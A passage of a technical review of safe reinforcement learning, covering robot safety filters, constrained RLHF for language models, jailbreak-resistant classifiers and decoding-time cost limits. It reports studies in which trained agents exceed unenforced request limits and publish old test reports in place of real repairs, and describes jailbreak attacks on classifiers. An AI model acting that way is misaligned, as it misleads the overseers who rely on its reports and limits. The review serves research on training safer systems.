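| Episode ends on violation | 56.0 (84.2) | 51.3 (87.6) | 68.1 (69.7) | 46.0 (69.1) |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 (75.9) | 53.5 (89.2) | 51.4 (68.9) | 41.6 (76.6) |
| CPO | 37.6 (65.3) | 40.5 (84.3) | 22.3 (46.9) | 30.6 (71.4) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2 (69.1) | 44.6 (91.5) | 63.0 (67.6) | 49.5 (75.7) |

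S2C won 76.5% of symmetric games and 77.5% of asymmetric ones, with safe rates of 90.0% and 87.9%. Adding the filter after training made the other agents safer in seven of the eight comparisons. Their win rates rose by at most 7.4 percentage points in the symmetric game, and three of the four fell by about 10 to 22 points in the asymmetric game, even though a violation loses the game. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them.

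An opponent can take advantage of such interruptions. Wu and colleagues measured how exploitable each agent was in the symmetric game by taking its strongest opponent's wins minus losses against it in the tournament. The difference was 11% of games against S2C and between 54% and 75% against the other agents, with or without the late filter.

The separation theorem also extends to games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The theorem does not cover opponents that may break the safety rules, but the tournament included unfiltered agents, and S2C beat them on average.

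In the symmetric game, PPO-Lagrangian with a filter added after training was slightly safer than S2C, but its win rate was 32 percentage points lower, so having the filter active during play cannot explain S2C's lead. Training with the filter may have helped the policy learn to work with it and spend less of its training falling over. Feints and sudden turns appeared noticeably earlier in S2C's training than in the others'. Continuing to train the finished agents with the filter active would help separate these effects, but Wu and colleagues did not do this.

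In trials against a human, S2C scored in seven of ten attacks, and the best of the other agents scored in five. None of those agents had the filter added after training, so the trials do not add evidence about when to add it.

### Filters used only in training

A robot may be unable to run its filter after training because the filter needs more computing power or more accurate sensors than the robot has. Its policy then has to learn to be safe without the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents a method for this case called SAILR. SAILR estimates the probability of eventual failure after the proposed action and after a backup policy's action. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes over.

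The learning algorithm treats each takeover as the end of the episode, with a reward of −1, so the policy is never rewarded for an action that the backup policy had to correct. In the drone experiment, by contrast, a policy with a small correction weight could rely on the filter and still get a high return.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the policy once the designer has removed the backup:

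$$V^{*} - V \le \frac{2P}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon, \qquad F \le F_{\text{backup}} + \varepsilon$$

*V* is the learned policy's discounted return, and *V*\* is the return of any policy it is compared with, such as the best safe one. *P* is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger a takeover, and *F* is the discounted probability of failure. ε is the gap between the learned policy's return and the best return in the training problem.

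With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best safe policy would trigger a takeover with probability 0.01, the intervention rule lowers the return by at most 2. The safety bound is harder to use because a policy that falls short by 1% of the highest possible return has ε = 1, and the bound then holds for any probability of failure. To guarantee that the policy fails at most 2 percentage points more often than the backup, ε would have to be 0.02.

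In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods. Its final policies performed well and could run safely without the backup.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of training with a filter matter. Their filter uses a control barrier function to limit how fast a robot may approach an obstacle. A separate safety reward penalises the policy for proposing a speed above that limit, and for the difference between the speed it proposes and the filter's safe speed.

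They trained agents with the filter, the safety reward, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random two-dimensional worlds with obstacles.

| Training | Success with filter in use | Success without filter in use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

An agent trained with the filter but no safety reward did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. Most of the ability to operate without the filter came from the safety reward. Training with the filter as well raised success by just 0.8 percentage points, less than the roughly 1.2 points of sampling error from using 1,000 test worlds alone. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points, which is better evidence that the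 filter helped. The filter's clearer benefit was during training, when it prevented violations and sped up learning.

The agent with neither part is a weak baseline because it lost only 1 unit of reward for a collision but could earn up to 20 in a single step by moving towards the goal. The agent with only the safety reward is a stronger comparison, but it differs from an ordinary penalised agent because calculating its reward required knowing what the filter would have done.

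Even when the policy was trained with both the filter and the safety reward, removing the filter after training raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues accept such an increase on a real humanoid because its sensors are noisy and its computing power is limited. Without a filter, their robot walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high. A policy trained with neither the filter nor the safety reward caught its feet on those stairs. The tests on the real robot did not include a policy trained with only the safety reward, so they do not show whether the filter was needed during training.

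## Safety constraints in the training of language models

A language model trained only to give answers that people find helpful may help with requests it should refuse, while one trained too hard to avoid harm may refuse almost everything. Since 2023, researchers have treated this as a constrained reinforcement learning problem in which harm is the cost. As with robots, the gain from adding the constraint depends on the baseline used for comparison. But for language models, the cost is usually a neural network's estimate of harm, which can be wrong.

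### From hazards to harmful answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. No simulator can measure whether a response is helpful, so developers ask people to compare pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This is the standard unconstrained method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

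The constrained version adds a cost model, which scores harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced it as the first combination of RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d$$

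*R* is the reward model's score, *C* is the cost model's score and *d* is the cost limit. The middle term penalizes drift from the starting model, π_ref, with a fixed weight, β. For each token, training subtracts β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities. If the starting model gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the new one gives it 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the deduction is 0.69β. This discourages the model from producing odd text that the reward model scores highly. Ordinary RLHF has the same term, so the term does not explain differences between the two methods.

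In robot tasks, the cost counts unsafe steps, so it cannot fall below zero. Dai and colleagues' cost model for language models gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. They first defined the constraint as every response scoring zero or less, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average to zero instead. Harmless responses can therefore offset harmful ones. For example, nine responses that score −1 and one that scores +9 average zero, which meets the limit. The advantage of negative scores is that the average can fall below the limit, which lets a Lagrange multiplier fall as well as rise.

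### Safe RLHF and ordinary preference training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and used a multiplier to adjust its weight during training.

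After three rounds of training, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues also summarised pairwise comparisons as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings based on human judgements imply that people would prefer the final model to the starting model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These gains are measured against a model that readily gave harmful answers. They also include the effect of new data, because before the second and third rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set. Two other comparisons come closer to testing the constraint itself.

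One experiment compared Safe RLHF with ordinary RLHF, using the responses from the first round but asking crowdworkers for a single overall preference. Ordinary RLHF made the model notably more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The comparison changes the labels as well as the objective, so some of Safe RLHF's advantage may come from clearer data. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on overall preference, against 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which presents a larger collection of separate preferences, also reports better helpfulness and harmlessness from training on both kinds.

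The other comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100 and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Weights of 5 or more gave up too much helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less gave up too much harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. This is evidence for the multiplier, because the penalised models had the same safety information. Dai and colleagues suggest that the multiplier falls once the model meets the limit, so training stops sacrificing helpfulness for more harmlessness than the limit requires. But they tried no weights between 2 and 5, and Spoor and colleagues, who searched much more finely on simulated robots, found no consistent winner between fixed and adjusted multipliers.

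Later work has mostly kept this formulation and tried to enforce the limit more reliably. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from the same pair of reward and cost models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint.

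### A penalty that switches on at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; J^{c}(\pi) - d\big)$$

The new penalty differs from the fixed penalties in earlier sections, which apply to every unit of cost. In the example of the robot with two routes, it can single out the even split between them, which an ordinary penalty could not. With any weight above 0.08, a robot that takes the hazardous route more than half the time loses more in penalty than it gains in reward, and one that takes it less than half the time gives up reward without reducing its penalty.

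Pandit and colleagues prove that if the weight λ is at least *R*_max/ε, where *R*_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100. The proof assumes that a policy within the limit never has a negative average reward. If rewards can be as low as −*R*_max, the weight must be twice as large. The result applies to a perfectly optimised model and bounds only the average score from the cost model, so it does not guarantee that any single response is safe. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight chosen by experiment.

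In their tests, a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 made the model only modestly safer than Safe RLHF. Nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as fiction or role play, now scored below the safety threshold. With the weight fixed at 30, every response scored below the threshold, but many now had low reward scores, including answers that had been safe and useful. Pandit and colleagues describe a significant drop in helpfulness. The experiment changed both the size of the weight and the way it was set, so an adjusted multiplier that could rise to 30 might have been just as strict.

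A second experiment separates the effect of the new penalty from that of the new cost model, which learns from safe or unsafe labels instead of rankings. Pandit and colleagues trained one model with each combination of penalty and cost model, and human evaluators judged the responses.

| Cost model | Method of enforcing the limit | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
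| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed weight above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing only the penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points, changing only the cost model raised it by 11.3, and changing both raised it by 29.6. A better measure of harm therefore helped at least as much as a better way of enforcing the limit. However, the prompts came from Pandit and colleagues' own evaluation set, and with only one model per combination, some of the differences may be due to chance. The advantage was smaller in their larger human comparison, on 1,172 prompts, where the new method won about 59% of comparisons with Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half.

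Pandit and colleagues also claim that their model, built on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, is safer than GPT-5 and a commercial model from Mistral. They compared the models on 40 jailbreak prompts. Their model gave unsafe responses to six (15%), but with so few prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%. They also labelled any content with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user wanted it for, so a commercial model that explained lock-picking to a novelist would fail even if its developer intended it to answer. The comparison did not measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would have ranked first.

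### Constraints on driving and arithmetic

A common way to train language models today is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response receives credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that this standardisation can distort the effect of a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the reward has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 within the group, while the cost has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the algorithm adds the weighted terms before standardising, the reward contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the cost contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The cost then has more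 influence than the reward, although its weight is a quarter as large. Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights, which restores the intended ratio of four to one.

They tested both versions on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. The score for a scene falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise it depends on factors such as progress and comfort. The constrained versions treated the first three violations as costs, each with a limit of 1% of scenes. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 on real scenes and on harder synthetic ones, where the car has to correct its course.

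| Training | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes | Progress, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 0.836 |
| GRPO, score as reward | 0.612 | 0.381 | 0.944 |
| GRPO, best hand-set weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 0.890 |
| PPO, score as reward | 0.589 | 0.415 | 0.862 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 0.721 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 0.868 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardised separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 0.796 |

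All six baselines without a cost limit, including three that the table leaves out, did worse than the starting model on both kinds of scene. They learned to make more progress but broke more rules. All three constrained methods improved on the starting model on real scenes. On synthetic scenes, two did and the third fell just below it.

Every baseline accounted for safety by including the driving rules in its reward. When the score itself is the reward, one violation reduces it to zero, so a nearly good trajectory can receive the same reward as a terrible one. Girgis and colleagues attribute the poor results to this. The other baselines used only two sets of fixed weights, one equal and one based on the starting model's weaknesses. A search like the one Spoor and colleagues ran might have found better weights. The older PPO-Lagrangian method did best on synthetic scenes, so the results support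 constrained training in general more clearly than they support the new version.

The arithmetic experiment used school-level word problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required the model to be correct, use the right format and give a whole number. At 7 billion parameters, constrained GRPO answered 88.7% of problems correctly with an average of 257 tokens. GDPO, a related method for several rewards without cost limits, averaged 127 tokens but answered 76.8% correctly. Constrained GRPO was also more accurate than GDPO at the two smaller sizes. The limit on errors evidently kept the model from sacrificing accuracy for brevity. Girgis and colleagues compared only trained models, so the experiment does not show how much any of them improved on the starting model. Its constraints also had nothing to do with safety.

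### When the reward pays for a violation

The largest gain from safety training comes from an experiment designed to make the constraint binding. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to carry out office and software tasks using tools. In one family of tasks, the model has to finish computing jobs using local computation and requests to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit, and extra requests finish more jobs, which earns more reward.

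Shen kept only tasks that passed two checks. A program first confirmed that the model could reach the basic goal without breaking the rules. It then confirmed that at least one rule-breaking strategy earned more than any permitted one:

$$V_c^{*} \le U_c < V(\tau_s)$$

*V*\*_c is the highest reward available within the rules, *U*_c is a proven upper bound on it, and *V*(τ_s) is the reward for a rule-breaking sequence of actions that Shen ran to confirm that it worked. The task is constructed so that the limit is provably binding, whereas researchers using earlier benchmarks had to train an unconstrained agent to find out whether a limit was binding.

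Shen then trained two copies of the model with GRPO. One received only the task reward. The other received the same reward, minus 1 if it broke a rule at any point in the episode, even if it later repaired the damage. The table compares both copies with the starting model on 24 new tasks, each attempted twice under a restricted request limit and twice under an expanded one.

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
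|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and earned more than any permitted strategy | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Average work done, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average work done, expanded | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

All three models reached the basic goal in every restricted attempt, so the differences in safe completion come entirely from rule-breaking. The two trained models differ by 66.7 percentage points. Training on task reward lowered safe completion by 47.9 points from the starting model, while training with the penalty raised it by only 18.8. Both models were given the same rules, but the one trained on task reward received more reward when it ignored them, so training reinforced that behavior.

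The starting model is therefore the more demanding baseline. If the 48 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the 18.8-point gain would run from about 4 to 34 points, but the true uncertainty is larger because each task was repeated. The 66.7-point gap is much too large to be testing noise. Shen evaluated only one trained model of each kind, so the results do not show how much another training run would differ.

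Most tasks in real training data probably don't reward violations, but a minority that do can be enough to teach a model to break rules. When only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, the model trained on task reward learned to break rules more slowly at first. It committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model trained for the same amount on only such tasks. But after 128 updates, its rate had reached 97.9%.

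In another family of tasks, the model repairs software and publishes a report that its repairs have passed their tests. The reward depends on the report, so the model can earn it by publishing an old one. With unrestricted permission, the starting model completed 0.926 of the required repairs, and the model trained on task reward completed 0.208. The model trained with the penalty completed 0.813. Violations in this family took the place of the required work, unlike those in the first family, which produced real but unauthorised work.

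The penalised model also followed rules it had not trained on, but much less reliably when several of them interacted. When each account had a separate allowance, it committed profitable violations in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 15 for the starting model and 75 for the model trained on task reward. In a new kind of task, where the rules for evidence and approval changed partway through, it finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 67.2% for the starting model and 53.1% for the task-reward model. When permission to use an outside supplier also changed, its rate was only 56.3%, compared with 42.2% and 45.3% respectively.

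Timing also mattered, as adding the penalty late only partly corrected the rule-breaking. Shen took a model that had already learned to break rules and continued training it with the penalty. On the computing jobs, it still broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a model that continued training on task reward alone.

### Whether a simple penalty is enough

Shen's method has no cost limit and no multiplier. Because the rule allows no violations, any penalty above the break-even value works in theory, as it did for the robot with two routes. Here that value is the difference in reward between the best strategy that breaks the rule and the best one that follows it.

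Shen knew the range of the rewards and could bound this gap for each task. Developers who want to limit the average harm of a chatbot's answers usually know neither the range nor the bound, and the failures of Dai and colleagues' fixed weights show how sensitive the results can then be to the choice of weight. Shen did not train a model with a multiplier, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. It does show that a large safety gain doesn't require a formal constraint when the violation is easy to detect and the goal is to eliminate it.

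### What safety training costs

Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that when models trained to reason step by step were then trained for safety, they became safer but worse at reasoning.

Newer results suggest that the loss of capability is not inevitable and that its size depends on which model is the baseline. With an expanded allowance, Shen's penalised model did more work than the starting model (0.965 against 0.834) and slightly less than the model trained on task reward (0.999). On software repair, however, it did less real work than the starting model. In Girgis and colleagues' driving experiment, the constrained model with the highest score on real scenes made less progress than the starting model (0.796 against 0.836) because it drove more carefully.

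Under a restricted allowance, Shen's penalised model did much less work than the model trained on task reward, 0.689 against 0.908. Most of that difference should not count as a loss of capability, because the task-reward model did much of its extra work through requests it had no permission to make. A fair measure of the loss would use tasks that the safety rules don't restrict, as under Shen's expanded allowance.

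### How far to trust cost models and automated judges

A constraint on a learned cost restricts whatever the cost model measures, which may differ from what people consider harmful. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched crowdworkers' safety labels 86% of the time and their harmlessness rankings 70% of the time. People agreed with each other on safety only about two thirds of the time, so no cost model could match all of them.

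Pandit and colleagues argue that learning from rankings makes the problem worse. Annotators who compare every pair among *k* responses produce *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* safety labels, so five responses yield ten comparisons and five labels. Each comparison pushes the less harmless response towards a higher cost, even when both are safe. In their example, one safe response has a cost of −0.9, and the rankings raise the cost of another safe response to +0.1, which counts as harmful.

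Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 labelled responses. It flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Their own cost model, trained on the same data, flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the unsafe ones. The test comes from a rival team, and its results imply that Safe RLHF's cost model is 58% accurate, far below the 86% that Dai and colleagues reported. The two teams probably used different versions or data. It is still plausible that the older model flags too many safe responses, because Pandit and colleagues show examples in which it gives a high cost to a refusal that contains words such as "dangerous" and "unethical".

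When human experts reviewed Safe RLHF's responses to 1,000 prompts, they found that 72 of the 786 responses the new cost model had classified as safe were unsafe (9%). The older model classified only 94 as safe, of which 8 were unsafe (also 9%). The new model is far less likely to reject a good answer, but its safe classifications are no more reliable. For the weight of 30, the finding that every response was safe relies on scores from the same cost model that guided the training. A language model under strong pressure to lower those scores may learn to exploit the cost model's mistakes, and human review would be needed to detect this.

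Automated judges have been more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much better one is than another. GPT-4 and human evaluators agreed that Safe RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the final model would beat the starting model on helpfulness about 80% of the time based on GPT-4's ratings, and 89% based on the human ratings. An error of that size could easily change the result of a close comparison, such as the one between Safe RLHF and the best fixed weights, which only GPT-4 judged.

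Shen avoids learned judges by checking for violations with a program that reads the full record of the model's actions. A reviewer can see which request exceeded the allowance and when. Such checks suit permissions, budgets and test reports, but no comparable program can decide whether a medical answer is misleading or a story contains usable instructions for a crime. Developers still depend on learned cost models for these problems. Dai and colleagues accept that safety training should be accompanied by checks before and after the model responds.

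## Safeguards outside the language model

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and put safety checks around it, much as an engineer puts a filter around a robot's policy. A classifier, usually another language model, screens prompts and responses and blocks those that look harmful. A decoding method has the model generate several candidate texts and selects among them by reward and cost. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, a permission check blocks any action the agent isn't authorized to take.

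### How the parts correspond

| | State | Unsafe set | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's safety filter | Position and speed | States from which the robot cannot avoid failure | Braking, or the closest safe action |
| Classifier | The conversation so far | Content that written rules forbid | Refuse, or stop the response partway |
| Decoding by reward and cost | The prompt and the candidate texts | No fixed set, only a cost score for each candidate | Another candidate |
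| Permission check | Permissions granted and actions taken so far | Actions outside the permissions | Refuse the action, ask the user or pause the agent |

A language model is easier to stop than a robot because it can stop after any token, while a moving robot needs room to brake. But the user may already have read the earlier text, so a classifier has to predict whether a response will become unsafe, as a robot's filter predicts a collision. Language-model agents are more like robots, because a sent message or a deleted file may be impossible to undo.

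The separation theorem assumes a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. Nobody can compute one for open-ended text, partly because the harm usually happens after the conversation ends and depends on who is reading. A chemistry student and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words, so a filter that has only the text to go on must treat them alike and will be wrong about one of them. People also disagree about what is harmful, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did about a third of the time. Even with an agreed definition, software could not check every possible text the way it checks every state of a small grid, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens.

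Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers typically find ways past defences that used to work.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains its classifiers from a written list of rules, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a constitution. The constitution includes forbidden subjects, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining school chemistry. A language model writes example prompts and responses from these rules. Anthropic then varies the examples by translation and paraphrase and trains the classifiers on them.

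One classifier reads the prompt. Another reads the response as the model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. In one version, the estimate after token *t* is the highest so far:

$$p_t = \max_{k \le t}\, \sigma(z_k)$$

Here *z*ₖ is the classifier's raw score after token *k*, and σ converts it to a probability. If *p*ₜ exceeds a threshold, the response stops. Because the maximum never falls, harmless text later in the response cannot offset a harmful passage.

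Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject. The participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response.

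The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests. In automated tests on chemical-weapons questions, an improved version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. These figures are not attack success rates, because an attempt that the model did not refuse may still have produced nothing useful. On real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

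The successor replaces the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and response together, because a response that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues record a serious failure when an attack gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

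| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Failures per million queries | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

The failure rates are uncertain evidence that the exchange classifier is better than the earlier design. If it were no better, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about one time in four. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this affected the comparison much.

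The saving in the last row comes partly from screening. A small classifier reads every exchange, using about a third of the compute of the large one, and passes on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two stages use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a closer check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this design to 2001 work on object detection in images, and cites evidence that screening with very little compute can keep most of the accuracy of a full language-model classifier.

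The final system screens with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing. It therefore uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the exchange classifier needs. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, the exchange classifier would add about 36% and the final system about 1%. In a trial, the final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of attacks, but experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort.

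### LARA: a cost limit applied at decoding

Classifiers block a response but do nothing to find a better one. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, present a method called LARA that chooses among a frozen model's own responses. It starts from the same constrained problem as Safe RLHF, with reward *R*, cost *C* and a penalty of weight β for drifting from the starting model. For any multiplier λ, this problem has an exact solution:

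$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\; e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model, π_ref, times exp((reward − weighted cost)/β). A smaller β gives reward and cost more influence.

Suppose the frozen model is equally likely to write two responses, and β is 1. Response A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ = 0, the formula gives A a probability of 73%, and the average cost is 0.46. With λ = 0.5, the two are equally likely, and the average cost is 0. With λ = 1, A's probability falls to 27% and the average cost to −0.46. If the limit on the average cost is 0, the right λ is 0.5.

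The robot with two routes jumped from always taking A to always taking B when the penalty passed 0.08. Here the penalty for drifting keeps the choice random, so the average cost changes smoothly and one multiplier gives the right mixture. LARA finds and uses it in five steps:

1. The frozen model writes 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, and the reward and cost models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the program reweights the responses with the formula and calculates their average cost.
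3. It raises λ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below, halving the range of possible values each time. The average cost never increases with λ, so this search works.
4. It repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and keeps a value near the top of the results, in case real prompts differ from the calibration prompts. This takes about two minutes.
5. In use, the model writes 20 responses to each new prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest *R* − λ*C*.

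Chittepu and colleagues prove that the error in λ shrinks as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is very loose. With β = 1, rewards and costs between −1 and 1, and λ at most 2, the part of the bound that comes from using only 20 responses is about 18,000, although the cost can never exceed 1. Their measurements are more informative. The table shows the results of varying the limit for a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

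| Cost limit | Multiplier | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None found | Limit not achievable |

Picking the most rewarding of 20 responses already satisfies the limit of −3, so that limit has no effect. As the limit tightens, the multiplier needed to meet it rises slowly and then steeply, and at −5 no multiplier can meet it. LARA can only choose among responses that the frozen model writes, while fine-tuning can teach the model to write others.

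### LARA against constrained fine-tuning

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with two methods that change the model's weights: Safe RLHF, and SafeDPO, which learns directly from preference data without reinforcement learning. For the Llama model, they used 1,024 test prompts and scored the responses with separate reward and cost models. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness.

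GPT-4o-mini also put Safe RLHF first and rated LARA about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings of LARA hardly changed whether the multiplier was 0, the calibrated 0.6 or an excessive 2.0. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models, so it seems to have rated general quality both times. They may be right, but the ratings would also hardly change if the penalty had little noticeable effect on the responses. Human ratings would help settle this.

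LARA also worked less well when it selected each token instead of a complete response. By the reward model's scores, the token-level versions were less helpful than the frozen model but more harmless. The strongest version used a score that predicts the future reward of an unfinished text, while the weakest scored unfinished text with a model trained on complete responses. The theory does not cover these versions, because the exact probability of a token depends on every way the response could continue.

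Even with complete responses, the limit applies to the average cost. If all 20 candidates are harmful, the user still receives one of them, so LARA is closer to constrained training than to a robot's filter. It also moves computation from training to use. The developer avoids fine-tuning the main model but still has to train reward and cost models, and every answer requires generating 20 candidates.

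### Training, safeguards or both

To separate the effects of safety training and external safeguards, a study would need to test a model with each alone and a model with both. Sharma and colleagues mainly compare a trained model with the same model plus classifiers, so the rise from 14% to over 95% shows what classifiers add to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2025 work for a stronger claim, that the whole system's robustness depends largely on that of the classifiers. Chittepu and colleagues tested constrained fine-tuning and decoding as alternatives. Running LARA on a model already trained with Safe RLHF would show whether the gains add up, and combining them might make stricter limits achievable.

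Developers tend to change several things at once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it in limited form after improving the model's training, adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions and giving users more control. The episode does not show which change helped most.

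### Permission checks and monitoring

In Shen's computing tasks, a permission check would have enforced the limit on requests to the outside service, whatever the model had learned. The check would have counted requests and refused any over the limit.

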